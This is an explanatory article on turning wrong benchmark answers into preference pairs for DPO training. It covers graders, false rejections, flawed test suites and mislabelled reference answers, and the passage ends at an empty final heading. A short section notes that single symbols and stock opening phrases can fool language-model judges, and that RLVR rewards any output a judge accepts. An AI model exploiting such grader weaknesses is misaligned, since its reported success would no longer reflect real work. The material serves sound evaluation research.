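# Building preference pairs from benchmark errors to fine-tune language models

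## How a wrong benchmark answer becomes a training pair

Developers measure a language model's abilities with benchmarks, which are fixed collections of questions with known answers. Running a benchmark usually produces a score, but it also identifies the questions the model got wrong, which developers can turn into training data. They pair the wrong answer to a question with a better one, label the better answer "chosen" and the wrong one "rejected", and train the model to favour the chosen answer. The question and its two labelled answers are called a preference pair, and training on such pairs is called preference fine-tuning.

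To turn a wrong benchmark answer into a training pair, someone must confirm that the answer was wrong, find a better one, and choose which of several wrong answers to reject. These decisions are harder than they look, and whether training produces a better model or only one with a higher score depends on them.

### Items, reference answers and graders

A benchmark item is a test question with a reference answer, which the benchmark treats as correct but which can be wrong. Programming benchmarks often use a set of tests instead of a reference answer. SWE-bench Verified, for instance, collects reported bugs from Python projects, and a fix passes if it makes the failing tests succeed without breaking any others.

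The grader compares the model's output with the reference answer and judges whether it is correct. It can be a rule, a program, another model or a person. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a practical guide from January 2026, describes the strengths and weaknesses of each. Programs are fast, cheap and reproducible, but they reject valid answers in unexpected formats. A model can grade free text, but its verdicts vary between runs and need checking against human judgments. Human experts provide the standard for the other two, but they are slow and expensive.

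An arithmetic benchmark item might read, "Pens come in packs of 12. Mira buys 5 packs and gives away 17 pens. How many are left?" The reference answer is 43, since 5 × 12 = 60 and 60 − 17 = 43.

A developer puts this question to a model eight times. The model picks each token partly at random, so the answers differ. Four end in "43" and one in "forty-three". Two end in 77, the result of adding 17 instead of subtracting it. The last ends in 53, a borrowing error in the subtraction. A grader that accepts both "43" and "forty-three" marks five answers right and three wrong.

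### Three ways to train on the same eight answers

Post-training is all the training a model receives after it has learnt to predict ordinary text, most of it from the web. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) divides post-training into three methods.

In supervised fine-tuning, the developer supplies a question and one good answer, and the model learns to imitate that answer as training raises the probability of each of its tokens. For the pens question, the answer might be a short worked solution ending in 43. Training doesn't use the wrong answers, the 77s and the 53, because the method learns only from examples to imitate.

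Preference fine-tuning can use wrong answers because it raises the probability of a whole chosen answer relative to a rejected one. A solution ending in 77 can therefore be the rejected half of a pair. Lambert associates the method mainly with style and with preferences that are hard to quantify, which fits its origins, when people read two replies and said which they liked better. Pairs built from benchmark errors use the method rather differently, because one answer is right and the other is wrong.

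Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) doesn't use pairs. The model generates answers during training, a grader checks them, and training makes the accepted ones more likely. Lambert and colleagues coined the term in 2024 for Tülu 3, an openly documented training recipe, and the Chinese model DeepSeek R1 made the method famous. A common RLVR algorithm, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), scores each answer relative to the model's other answers to the same question. *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues, 2025) used a version that subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward. If a right answer gets 1 and a wrong one 0, the eight pen answers average 5/8, so each right answer scores +0.375 and each wrong one −0.625.

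GRPO and preference tuning can use the same verdicts, and much of the difference between them is timing. GRPO needs fresh answers from the current model and a grader running throughout training. Developers can prepare preference pairs weeks earlier, using answers from another model or a person. They often combine the methods. According to Lambert, Tülu 3 was trained on about a million supervised fine-tuning examples, then about a million preference pairs, then with RLVR on about 10,000 prompts.

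### From eight samples to fifteen pairs

Lanchantin and colleagues, most of them at Meta, built preference pairs from graded mathematics answers. They started with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open model, and NuminaMath, a large collection of problems with reference answers. Before sampling, they removed proofs because a grader that matches final answers cannot check them, multiple-choice questions because a model can pick the right option without any useful reasoning, and machine-written problems because their reference answers may be wrong. That left 261,440 problems.

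First, the model answers each question several times at a temperature of 1.0, so it draws tokens in proportion to its unaltered probabilities. These samples show the mistakes that this particular model makes, such as answering 77, which another model might never do.

Then the grader compares each answer with the reference answer. Plain string comparison works poorly here because the same number can be written in many ways, such as 2/4, 1/2 and 0.5. Lanchantin and colleagues therefore used Math-Verify, a program that checks whether two expressions are mathematically equal. In the pens example, a grader that only looks for the characters "43" would wrongly reject "forty-three".

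A disputed item, where the output and reference answer disagree and it is unclear which is right, needs a closer look before anyone trains on it. Anthropic suggests that an item is sound if two experts working independently would reach the same verdict on an answer. It also warns that when a strong model fails an item on every one of many attempts, the most likely explanation is that the item is broken, not that the model is incapable. This matters more here than in ordinary testing, because someone looking for errors to train on will naturally collect those items. The pens item is not disputed, since anyone can do the sum.

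The developer next chooses one right and one wrong answer to pair. Any of the five right answers can go with any of the three wrong ones, so there are 5 × 3 = 15 possible pairs. Ten of them reject a 77 and five reject the 53, so a developer who used all fifteen would train twice as much against the wrong operation as against the slip. Lanchantin and colleagues used a simpler method, drawing one right and one wrong answer at random.

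If the model's sampled answers to a question were all right or all wrong, they could not form a preference pair, so the question was skipped for that training step. In the runs that mixed mathematics with general chat, this removed roughly half the NuminaMath questions in each batch. The need for both right and wrong samples is a problem for learning from benchmark errors, because when the model always fails a question, the chosen answer has to come from somewhere other than its own samples.

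### The DPO loss

Training needs a loss, a number that measures how badly the model is doing on the data and that training pushes down. For preference pairs the standard choice is direct preference optimization (DPO), which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, introduced. Until then, developers had first trained a separate reward model to predict which answers people prefer, and had then used reinforcement learning to raise the predicted reward. DPO does the job in one stage, directly on the pairs. For a single pair the loss is

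$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\!\left(\beta\left[\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_c\mid x)}{\pi_0(y_c\mid x)}-\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_r\mid x)}{\pi_0(y_r\mid x)}\right]\right)$$

and training minimises its average over all pairs. The symbols are as follows.

- $x$ is the question, $y_c$ the chosen answer and $y_r$ the rejected answer.
- $\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$ is the probability that the model in training gives to the whole answer $y$, which is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. The subscript $\theta$ stands for the model's weights, the numbers that training changes.
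- $\pi_0(y\mid x)$ is the probability of the same answer under the starting model, a frozen copy of the model from before this training. (Rafailov and colleagues write it $\pi_{\text{ref}}$.)
- $\log$ is the natural logarithm.
- $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ is the logistic function, which turns any number into one between 0 and 1.
- $\beta$ is a positive number that the developer sets. It controls how strongly the loss holds the model to its starting point.

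Each fraction measures how much more likely an answer has become since training began. The difference of the two logarithms is therefore the chosen answer's gain over the rejected one, and the DPO loss falls as that gain grows. The loss can fall even while the chosen answer becomes less probable, as long as the rejected answer's probability drops by a larger factor. Only the labels indicate which answer is correct, so swapping them would train the model towards 77.

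Before the first update the two models are identical, so both fractions equal 1, both logarithms are 0, and the loss is −log ½ ≈ 0.693 for every pair. If, after some training, a solution ending in 43 has become twice as likely as at the start and a solution ending in 77 half as likely, the bracket is log 2 − log ½ ≈ 1.386. With β = 0.5 the logistic function gives 2/3 and the loss drops to 0.405. With β = 0.1 it drops only to 0.626. A smaller β leaves more loss that further changes can remove, so the model ends up further from where it began.

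The formula looks arbitrary, but it follows from the older method in a few steps. Rafailov and colleagues start from the goal that reinforcement learning already had: make the expected reward $r(x,y)$ high, minus a penalty of β times the distance between the trained model and the starting model. (The distance is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far two probability distributions lie apart.) The model that does best at this has a known form,

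$$\pi^*(y\mid x)=\frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_0(y\mid x)\,e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}$$

where $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. It is a sum over every possible answer, and nobody can afford to compute it. Solving for the reward instead gives

$$r(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_0(y\mid x)}+\beta\log Z(x)$$

The Bradley–Terry model assumes that a judge prefers $y_c$ to $y_r$ with probability $\sigma(r(x,y_c)-r(x,y_r))$. This depends only on the difference between the two rewards, so $Z(x)$, which is the same for both answers, cancels and leaves only probabilities that a computer can look up. Replacing $\pi^*$ with the model in training and taking the negative logarithm gives the DPO loss. The 2/3 in the example is the probability that a judge would prefer the 43 to the 77, given the rewards implied by the model's changes. The assumption suits people, who waver and disagree, better than it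 suits arithmetic, where 43 is always the better answer.

### Testing on unseen items

After training, the model is tested on questions it was not trained on. An item that supplied a training pair can't be used for this test, because a higher score on it may show only that the model has learned that item. *EAVer* (2026) describes a system that checks the factual claims in long texts. Its developers built 794 preference pairs, using the system's own wrong verdicts as the rejected responses. To avoid this problem, they drew the pairs from a pool separate from their development and test sets and removed any pair whose question and response overlapped with those sets.

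Lanchantin and colleagues held out 1,980 NuminaMath problems each for validation and testing, and added two outside tests. On one of these, Math500, the model scored 47.4% before training, averaged over 50 attempts per problem. DPO on pairs built from answers generated once, before training, raised this to 53.7%. Building the pairs from new answers generated at every step raised it to 58.7%, about the same as RLVR with GRPO (58.1%). Gains on the held-out NuminaMath problems were smaller, from 33.9% to 36.4% with the fixed answers and 39.6% with new ones.

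### Preference pairs in current training practice

By 2026 attention had shifted to newer recipes, which Lambert describes as training several specialist models, largely by reinforcement learning, and then distilling them into one model that learns to reproduce what the specialists do. He also notes that the developers of the leading models do not publish their full procedures, so outsiders cannot tell how many pairs those models are trained on. Pairs are still common in published recipes, though they appear in different places and their labels come from different sources.

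MiroThinker-1.7, a research agent that searches the web over many steps, is the closest match to learning from benchmark errors. *MiroThinker-1.7 & H1* (2026) describes running DPO after supervised fine-tuning and before a final stage of GRPO. Each half of a pair is a complete record of the agent's work on a question, sampled from the fine-tuned model, and the correctness of the final answer is the "sole ranking signal". The developers avoided rules about how many steps a good attempt should have because they thought such rules introduce biases. However, they also filtered the pairs, so that a chosen record must contain coherent reasoning and an explicit plan, and a rejected record must reach a valid final answer, which excludes crashes and unfinished attempts.

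The French company Mistral uses a second model to label answers when training its small Ministral 3 models. According to *Ministral 3* (2026), the model in training writes two answers, and the second model estimates the probability that each is the better one. The loss then weights both answers by those probabilities instead of treating one as the winner. An answer that repeats itself endlessly loses automatically. In the reasoning versions, this stage comes after GRPO and is meant to improve conversation and fit users' preferences.

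The Japanese project LLM-jp trains its models with supervised fine-tuning and then DPO, without reinforcement learning. In *LLM-jp-4*, Liu, Kawahara and colleagues (2026) report using β = 0.5 for DPO, with 154,561 pairs for the smaller model and 144,131 for the larger. The model answers each prompt four times, and a judge model, gpt-oss-120b, scores most answers from 1 to 10 for helpfulness. The highest-scoring answer becomes the chosen one and the lowest-scoring the rejected one, provided that the top score exceeds 6 and the gap is at least 2. The developers also drop pairs in which one answer is more than 1.5 times as long as the other.

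The LLM-jp judge scores answers on correctness, depth, creativity and several other criteria. If all four answers to the pens question ended in 43, a clear solution could score 9 and a muddled one 6, and the two would pass the score filter as chosen and rejected. When the labels come from a reference answer instead, two right answers are paired only if the grader makes a mistake.

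## When a mismatch with the reference answer is an error

In the pens example, a grader that looks only for the characters "43" rejects "forty-three" along with the 77s and the 53. But "forty-three" is correct, and training the model to avoid it would teach the model nothing about arithmetic.

When building preference pairs, a mismatch with the reference answer counts as an error only if the model's output is at fault. A mismatch can also occur because the grader doesn't recognise the form of a correct output, which is a false rejection, or because the reference answer is wrong. The form of an output can still be an error if the question specified a different one. If the pens question had included the instruction "answer in digits", a developer could reasonably train against "forty-three", but as a failure to follow instructions rather than an arithmetic error.

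The strict grader accepts four of the eight answers and rejects four, which gives 4 × 4 = 16 possible pairs. In 4 of these, a quarter of the total, the chosen answer is "43" and the rejected one is "forty-three". These are tied pairs, because both answers are right. A reversed pair would require the grader to make two mistakes on the same question, accepting a wrong answer and rejecting a right one. The problem is worse on questions that the model has mastered. If all eight answers were right and one was in words, there would be no error to learn from, but the strict grader would still produce seven pairs, all of which reject a correct answer.

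### Graders that compare final answers

An exact-match grader extracts the final answer from the output, usually from a place the prompt specifies, and checks whether it is the same string as the reference answer. A symbolic grader checks whether the two are mathematically equal. Both are rule-based and miss equivalences that depend on context. *From Accuracy to Robustness* (Huang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) gives the examples of "3 hours" and "180 minutes", and of 0.5π and 90° in a geometry problem.

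Much smaller differences can also cause a false rejection. In *Where the Verifier Fails*, Xin (2026) rewrote 4,990 reference answers in ways that cannot change their meaning, such as adding a full stop. Any rejection of such a rewrite is a mistake, so nobody needs to judge the cases by hand. Four graders accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of the rewrites. Two of them were settings of the same program, Math-Verify, which Lanchantin and colleagues used to build their pairs. With its default setting, whitespace and punctuation caused 93.0% of the failures. These results show that a developer can remove many false rejections by cleaning up strings. The percentages don't estimate how often the graders fail in use, because real models produce these variants less often than the test did.

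Xin also found a grader that accepted wrong answers. It allowed a relative difference of one part in 10,000 between two numbers, so an answer that was off by one, such as 10,001 for 10,000, passed if and only if the reference answer was at least 10,000.

Huang and colleagues tested such graders on real model outputs. They took 1,000 questions from each of four mathematics datasets, had several models answer them, and used GPT-4o to label the answers. GPT-4o's labels agreed closely with human judgments on 1,000 examples. When they ran three rule-based graders on one strong model's answers, more than 99% of the accepted answers were correct, but the graders rejected 14% of the correct answers on average, and about 22% on the hardest dataset. The graders rejected a larger share of correct answers from stronger models, because the questions that only strong models can solve tend to have answers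 that are hard to match by rule.

### How many of the rejected answers are right

Someone collecting errors sees only the answers that the grader rejected, so they need to know what share of those answers are right. That share can be much larger than the grader's false rejection rate.

In *TinyV*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2025) measured what share of the answers rejected by a rule-based grader, Prime Verifier, were correct. They had a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model answer each of more than 250,000 mathematics problems four times, and kept the 226,000 answers that were in the required format but that the grader had rejected. Two other language models then compared each one with the reference answer, and the researchers counted it as correct only if both models judged it correct. By this standard, 87,000 of the rejected answers, or 38.5%, were correct. The researchers checked 200 of these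 by hand and disagreed with one. They did not report a similar check of the answers they had counted as wrong, so the true share could be higher.

The most common cause was ordinary language, such as "forty-three", in the output or the reference answer. This was followed by formatting and differences in notation, such as an interval in one and an inequality in the other.

The abstract of *TinyV* describes the figure as a share of all the model's responses, which it is not. The model wrote over a million answers, so the 87,000 false rejections are less than 9% of the total. They make up 38.5% of the rejected answers because there were far fewer of those. Suppose a model answers a share $a$ of questions correctly, and the grader rejects a share $f$ of right answers but never accepts a wrong one. Then

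$$\text{share of rejected answers that are right}=\frac{af}{af+(1-a)}$$

Huang and colleagues found that one rule-based grader rejected about 8% of right answers from reasoning models ($f = 0.08$). At that rate, if the model is right half the time, 7% of the rejected answers are right. If it is right 80% of the time, the share is 24%, and at 95% it is 60%. A developer who trains a model on its errors, then collects new ones from the improved model with the same grader, should therefore expect false rejections to make up a larger share of the errors in each round.

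False rejections also exclude questions that could have produced good pairs. When Xu and colleagues trained a model with GRPO, Prime Verifier marked every sampled answer wrong for about half the questions early in training, while the language models did so for only 35%. A developer using Prime Verifier to build pairs from the model's own samples would have skipped the remaining roughly 15% of questions, although the model had answered them correctly in some or all of its samples.

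### Tests for code

Running a program against tests avoids counting a difference in form as an error, since two programs can look different and behave the same way. The usual weakness is incomplete tests. *SWE-ABS* (2026) distinguishes tests that never run the relevant part of the code from tests that run it without checking the behaviour that matters.

*Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (2025) gives an example from seaborn, a Python library for drawing charts. The library mishandled missing values when fitting a curve to x and y data. The test covered only the case where both x and y had missing values, and an incorrect fix passed.

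*UTBoost* (2025) describes a system that generates additional tests for SWE-bench. In SWE-bench Lite, a smaller selection of the benchmark, these tests showed that 170 of the 599 fixes that had passed the original tests (28.4%) were wrong. In SWE-bench Verified, 92 of 584 (15.7%) were wrong. *What's in a Benchmark?* (2026) cites two lower estimates. In a manual review of 251 fixes by one system, 12.75% were wrong but passed. A study of three systems on SWE-bench Verified found that 7.8% of the fixes that passed were wrong.

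Extra tests can be wrong as well. Zhang's *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) compared the original tests of MBPP, a set of short Python exercises, with an extended version. Zhang examined the programs that earned a reward under the original tests but failed the extended ones, and found that only about half were wrong. An audit that relies on stricter tests alone can therefore overstate the number of false acceptances.

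### Why some graders reject too much and others accept too much

A rule-based answer checker rejects an output unless its rules can show that the output equals the reference answer. The rules cover only some of the many ways to write a right answer, so the checker can reject right answers, but it rarely accepts wrong ones. A test suite has the opposite default. It accepts a program unless a test fails, so a program that goes wrong only on untested inputs will pass.

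The details of a grader can reverse this tendency. In *Checking the Checkers*, Gupta and Joshi (2026) surveyed 58 studies of grader errors and concluded that the direction of the errors depends on what a grader checks and who built it. For instance, when language models wrote tests to repair weak test suites, 61.9% of the new tests were defective and rejected even the benchmark's own solution.

Human-written tests can also reject correct answers. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 problems that its model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six software engineers reviewed each problem, and they found serious faults in the tests or description for 59.4% of the problems. In 35.5% of the problems, the tests required details of the code that the description never mentioned. One test imported a function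 called `get_annotation`, so a correct fix failed if it gave the function another name or didn't include it. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for extra features that nobody had asked for.

The audits by *UTBoost* and OpenAI seem to conflict because they examined different parts of the same benchmark. *UTBoost* examined fixes that had passed, where the only possible mistakes are false acceptances. OpenAI examined problems that a strong model kept failing, where false rejections are concentrated. A developer building preference pairs takes chosen answers from the passes and rejected answers from the failures, so the pairs contain both kinds of mistake. The `get_annotation` failures are not errors in the sense defined above, because the model had no way to know what the tests required.

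OpenAI then recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, but later withdrew the recommendation. In *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, OpenAI estimates that about 30% of that benchmark's tasks are also broken, some because the tests are too strict and others because they accept incomplete fixes.

### Grading free text

When the reference answer is a sentence or a paragraph, developers have sometimes used similarity metrics to find errors. BLEU and ROUGE, which come from research on translation and summarisation, count the words and phrases that an output shares with the reference. They are poor at finding errors because a wrong answer can score higher than a right one. If the reference is "Mira has 43 pens left", the wrong output "Mira has 77 pens left" shares four words out of five, while the correct output "There are forty-three remaining" shares none. Newer metrics compare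 numerical representations of meaning and handle paraphrase better, but they can still give a high score to two sentences that differ only in a number. All these metrics also need a cut-off score, and there may be none that separates right answers from wrong ones.

A language model can instead judge the output against the reference answer. *Strategy Executability in Mathematical Reasoning* (2026) gives typical instructions for this. The judge sees the problem, the reference solution and the final answer, but not the reasoning behind that answer. It must accept equivalent forms, such as 1/2 and 0.5, but be strict about numbers and signs. Such a judge should recognize "forty-three" as 43.

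Judges make mistakes of their own, and more often by accepting. The table gives rates that Gupta and Joshi collected from several studies.

| Grader | Material | Right answers rejected | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules | Math500 | 10.4% | 0% |
| Rules | General science questions | 42–65% | not reported |
| Language model | Math500 | 16.2% | 33.6% |
| AceMath-7B-RM, a reward model | Correct answers and artificially corrupted ones | 39.2% | 2.0% |

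The last row is an exception to the pattern, so a developer has to measure the particular judge instead of relying on its type. Some judges also accept outputs that contain no answer. Gupta and Joshi cite an experiment in which single symbols and stock opening phrases fooled Llama-3-70B 80.6% of the time on average and GPT-4o 14.6% of the time. Ordinary samples rarely look like this, so the weakness matters less for pairs built once from a fixed set of answers than for RLVR, where training rewards any output the judge accepts. *AutoVerifier* (2026) raises another practical drawback, which is that a trained judge's criteria are hidden in its weights, so a developer can't read and edit them like a rule.

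Combining the two methods works better than either alone. Huang and colleagues applied rules first, then used a small language model to check only the answers the rules had rejected. This raised the share of right answers accepted by about 3 percentage points, and more than 98% of accepted answers were still correct. The arrangement suits pair-building because the model rechecks exactly the answers that would otherwise become the rejected halves of pairs. In a separate test on answers that rules had rejected, however, a 7-billion-parameter judge recovered only 59% of the right answers, and about a fifth of the answers it accepted were wrong. The best judge tested, which was trained for the task, recovered 86%, and a tenth of the answers it accepted were wrong.

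### Why not use a reward model's scores

A reward model needs no reference answer, so a developer could use one to score all eight pen answers, then choose the highest-scoring answer and reject the lowest, without worrying about graders.

The scores don't track correctness closely enough. In *Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data*, Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026) sampled several answers to each question in GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems like the one about pens. They scored the answers with a reward model and separately compared each final number with the reference answer. The scores of right and wrong answers overlapped substantially, and some right answers scored lower than wrong answers to the same question, so pairs built from the scores would sometimes have preferred the wrong answer. For their GSM8K test pairs, they took the labels from the reference answers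 and kept only pairs in which the right answer outscored the wrong one by at least 2 points. They still built their training pairs from the scores, because they were studying what a reward model learns from such pairs.

The overlap isn't surprising, because reward models learn from judgments of whole replies, and a solution that adds 17 reads as fluently as one that subtracts it.

Developers were already dividing the work this way in 2024, using reward models only where there was no reference answer. NVIDIA's *Nemotron-4 340B Technical Report* (2024) calls its use of reference answers "Ground-Truth-as-a-Judge". For questions from the training sets of GSM8K and MATH, a set of harder mathematics problems, NVIDIA used the reference answer to identify the correct response, which became the chosen one. It used small programs to do the same for checkable instructions. Most prompts had no objective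 answer. For those, NVIDIA first asked a language model to compare two responses twice, with the order swapped, and kept the pair only if the verdicts agreed. It later switched to a reward model, which picked the better response in 87% of difficult chat comparisons, against 54% for the language model.

### Hard cases

A model can reach the right answer by invalid reasoning. Suppose it works out 12 × 5 as 50, misreads 17 as 7, and concludes that 50 − 7 = 43. The final answer matches the reference, so there is no error by the definition above, and any grader that checks only final answers will accept it. Gupta and Joshi note that whether to accept such an answer depends on what the developer wants to reward. If the aim is valid reasoning, accepting it is a mistake. That should usually be the aim when building preference pairs, because the model learns to produce the chosen answer, including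 any mistakes in its reasoning.

Wrong reasoning can reach the right answer more easily on some tasks than on others. Hwang, Kim and colleagues (2024) argue in *SELF-EXPLORE* that when the answer can be any number, a correct one strongly suggests sound reasoning. As indirect support, they had GPT-4 rate solutions to 100 GSM8K questions out of 5. A model trained with DPO on pairs labelled only by final answers scored 4.19 for logical robustness and 4.15 for correctness, while a model trained only to imitate its own correct solutions scored 3.87 and 3.86. Ratings by another model on 100 questions are weak evidence, but they give no sign that training on these pairs damaged the reasoning.

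The argument fails for multiple-choice questions, as Hwang and colleagues acknowledge. A model that guesses at random eight times on each four-option question will give at least one right and one wrong answer to about 90% of the questions. Those questions would yield pairs in which the chosen answer is no better reasoned than the rejected one. Lanchantin and colleagues removed multiple-choice questions for this reason. A developer who wants to keep them can remove the options and ask for the answer directly, if the question still makes sense.

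A truncated answer is one that stops at the length limit before reaching a conclusion. Graders normally mark it wrong. The judge instructions in *Strategy Executability in Mathematical Reasoning* put missing answers in the same category as incorrect ones. But an output that stops after "60 − 17 =" contains no mistake, and the developer chose the limit that cut it off. Gupta and Joshi report that in RLVR, penalising truncated answers adds noise to the reward, and that leaving them out helps when the limit is short but not when it is long. This fits the definition of an error, because the developer's choice of a short limit is often what causes the cut-off, while a model that still hasn't finished under a long limit has probably gone wrong. It makes sense to rerun the question with a higher limit and count the truncated answer as an error only if the model still doesn't finish.

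The grader can also fail to return a verdict. One of the four graders that Xin tested crashed or gave no verdict on 12.7% of the harmless rewrites, but judged the rest correctly. Recording those failures as wrong answers would have created false rejections. Such cases need a third label, "no verdict", and should be left out of the preference pairs.

Abstentions are harder to classify. If the model replies "I don't know" to the pens question, the mismatch with 43 is the model's error, because the question contains everything needed to answer it. But unlike 77, the reply gives Mira's friends no false information. If answers are graded only as correct or incorrect, both replies are incorrect. Developers can then build pairs that favor 43 over the abstention, but none that favor the abstention over 77, so the training data discourages abstaining without ever favoring it over a wrong guess. Developers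 who care about this difference have to label abstentions separately.

For some questions, the right answer is to abstain. NVIDIA trained its model to decline requests it could not carry out, such as those that need internet access. The reference answer for such an item should be an abstention, so that a confident answer counts as an error.

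## Disputed items: when the reference answer may be wrong

Suppose whoever wrote the pens question had added 17 instead of subtracting it and recorded 77 as the reference answer. A perfect grader would then accept the two 77s and reject the other six answers, five of which are right. That gives 2 × 6 = 12 possible pairs. Ten are reversed, with a 77 chosen over a 43, and two are tied, with a 77 chosen over the 53. One wrong reference answer is enough to produce a reversed pair, whereas a grader has to make two mistakes on the same question to produce one.

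That mistake is easy to catch, but on a harder item it may be unclear whether the model, the reference or both are wrong. The question may also have more than one good answer. If Mira "buys 5 packs of 12 pens and gives away 2", she has 58 pens left if she gave away pens and 36 if she gave away packs.

### Why wrong references collect among the errors

Wrong reference answers, like false rejections, can be far more common among a model's apparent errors than they are overall. A good model disagrees with wrong references much more often than with right ones.

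Let $e$ be the share of items whose reference answer is wrong, and let $a$ be the share of the remaining, sound items that the model answers correctly. Assume that the grader makes no mistakes and that the model disagrees with every wrong reference. Wrong references then cause mismatches on a share $e$ of all items, and the model's own errors cause mismatches on a share $(1-e)(1-a)$. This gives

$$\text{share of mismatches with a wrong reference}=\frac{e}{e+(1-e)(1-a)}$$

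If 20 of a benchmark's 1,000 items have wrong references ($e$ = 2%), a model that is right on 60% of the other 980 makes 392 errors of its own. Wrong references then account for 20 of 412 mismatches, or about 5%. A model that is right on 97% makes only about 29 errors of its own, so wrong references account for 20 of about 49 mismatches, or about 40%. The table shows the same calculation for other values.

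| Wrong references in the benchmark | Model right on 60% of sound items | 80% | 90% | 97% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2% | 5% | 9% | 25% |
| 2% | 5% | 9% | 17% | 40% |
| 5% | 12% | 21% | 34% | 64% |

The formula's denominator is the share of answers that don't match the reference, which a developer already knows from the benchmark score. If a model scores 95% and 2% of the references are wrong, about two fifths of its apparent errors are suspect.

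Models agree with some wrong references. If the model disagrees with only a share $c$ of them, $ec$ replaces $e$ in the numerator and in the first term of the denominator, which lowers the result. *Hard or Mislabeled?* (Guo, 2026) uses an equivalent formula and provides data to test it from ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs whose 50,000 validation images people have relabelled twice. By one relabelling, 11.1% of the original labels are wrong. ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, disagreed with the original label on about a quarter of the images. If it had disagreed with every wrong label, 44% of those disagreements would have involved a wrong label. The measured share was 28%, which implies that the classifier reproduced more than a third of the wrong labels. A language model can also reproduce a wrong reference, either because it saw the answer in training or because it makes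 the same mistake as the item's writer.

The share of items with wrong references is higher among those the model fails on every attempt than among those it fails on a single attempt. Suppose the model that is right 60% of the time fails all eight attempts on only 5% of the sound items, and always disagrees with the wrong references. Then 29% of the items it never gets right have wrong references, compared with 5% of its mismatches on a single attempt. This arithmetic underlies Anthropic's warning about items that a strong model always fails.

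The formula also treats $e$ and $a$ as independent of difficulty. Question writers probably make more mistakes on hard items, which models also tend to fail, so it is safer to apply the formula separately to easy and hard items. False rejections by the grader add mismatches where the model's answer and the reference are both correct.

The reference and the model's answer can both be wrong. If the reference for the pens question were 77 and the model answered 53, the model's answer would still be an error to learn from after the reference was corrected.

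### Audits of benchmark labels

Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues (*Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?*, 2025) revised parts of fifteen older benchmarks to produce what they call platinum benchmarks, on which a perfect model could score 100%. They gave each question to several leading models and inspected every question where at least one model's answer didn't match the reference answer. They corrected wrong reference answers to sound questions, and removed questions that contradicted themselves, were ambiguous or lacked information.

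The researchers examined 3,062 questions from the fourteen text benchmarks. They removed 310 and corrected the reference answers of only 26. So when an item is faulty, the problem is usually in the question, and a new reference answer will not fix it. For example, one GSM8K question begins with ten stalls of cows and later refers to twenty. More than half of the removed questions came from three reading-comprehension benchmarks, where many questions allow too many answers to list. On the fifteenth benchmark, which asks about pictures, the researchers removed 352 of 600 questions.

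The paper's table of counts lists 27 of 300 GSM8K questions (9%) as faulty, although its introduction gives 5%. Leading models were then scoring about 95% on GSM8K, so they disagreed with the reference answer on about 5% of questions. If 9% were faulty, the models must have given the reference answer to many of the faulty ones. Using several models helped because a disagreement from any one of them was enough to prompt an inspection.

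The audit also found real model errors. On most of the revised benchmarks, no model scored 100%. Most models, for instance, failed a question that said someone stirred coffee with a pen and "it got full of ink", then asked whether "it" was the pen or the coffee. A developer who dismissed all the remaining failures on an old benchmark as bad labels would miss these errors by strong models.

Nahum, Calderon and colleagues (2024), in *Are LLMs Better than Reported?*, took 160 items from each of four datasets that ask whether one text is consistent with another. They combined the answers of four language models, each given four different prompts. Where the combined answer differed from the original label, two experts settled the item. They first judged it independently, seeing the items in shuffled order and without the original label or the models' answer, then discussed any disagreements.

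| Dataset | Task | Models disagreed with the label | Label was wrong | Disagreements where the label was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNBM | Summaries | 39.4% | 16.9% | 43% |
| BEGIN | Dialogue | 34.4% | 21.2% | 62% |
| VitaminC | Fact checking | 17.5% | 8.1% | 46% |
| PAWS | Paraphrases | 22.5% | 6.2% | 28% |

The last column is the third divided by the second. Since each item has only two possible labels, the models were right whenever the label was wrong, so pairs built from these mismatches would have been reversed in 28–62% of cases. When the models were more than 95% confident, the original label was wrong over two-thirds of the time. The experts were two of the paper's authors, who knew that every item they saw was a disagreement but not which label the models had chosen.

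Guo's 2026 audit measures what happens when developers collect hard items. Guo ran 66 classifiers on the ImageNet validation images and kept the 1,892 that all of them got wrong. Of those on which the relabellers had reached a decision, 61% had a wrong label, and another 26% had a correct label but showed several labelled objects. Only 11% were the kind of hard image a developer would want, with a single, correctly labelled object that no classifier recognised. Across many such filters, the share of wrong labels rose by a factor of about 1.4 each time the number of images kept halved. Picking the images where the classifiers gave the label the lowest average probability, a common way to search for label errors, produced almost the same share, 58%. Keeping only the items that every model fails is therefore much like searching for bad labels.

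These percentages come from photographs and may not apply to text. They also depend on who did the relabelling. The two relabellings agreed on whether a label was right for only 86% of the images, and in the second, 69% of the images that every classifier got wrong counted as mislabelled.

*IslamicTurathBench* (2026), a text benchmark that tests knowledge of Islamic scholarship, reports a lower rate. Experts re-reviewed 462 draft items selected using model results. They corrected 112 (24%) and passed the other 350 unchanged. In 78 cases the correction involved the reference answer.

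Human review after filtering seems to help. ImageNet-A consists of clear pictures of single objects that people selected from images a classifier got wrong. One annotator who relabelled a sample without seeing the original labels found 10% of them wrong, about the same as in ImageNet. When Guo applied the same filter to ImageNet's validation images without the human step, 24.1% of the images it kept were mislabelled. The two sets contain different images, so the comparison is only suggestive.

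### Dropping the item

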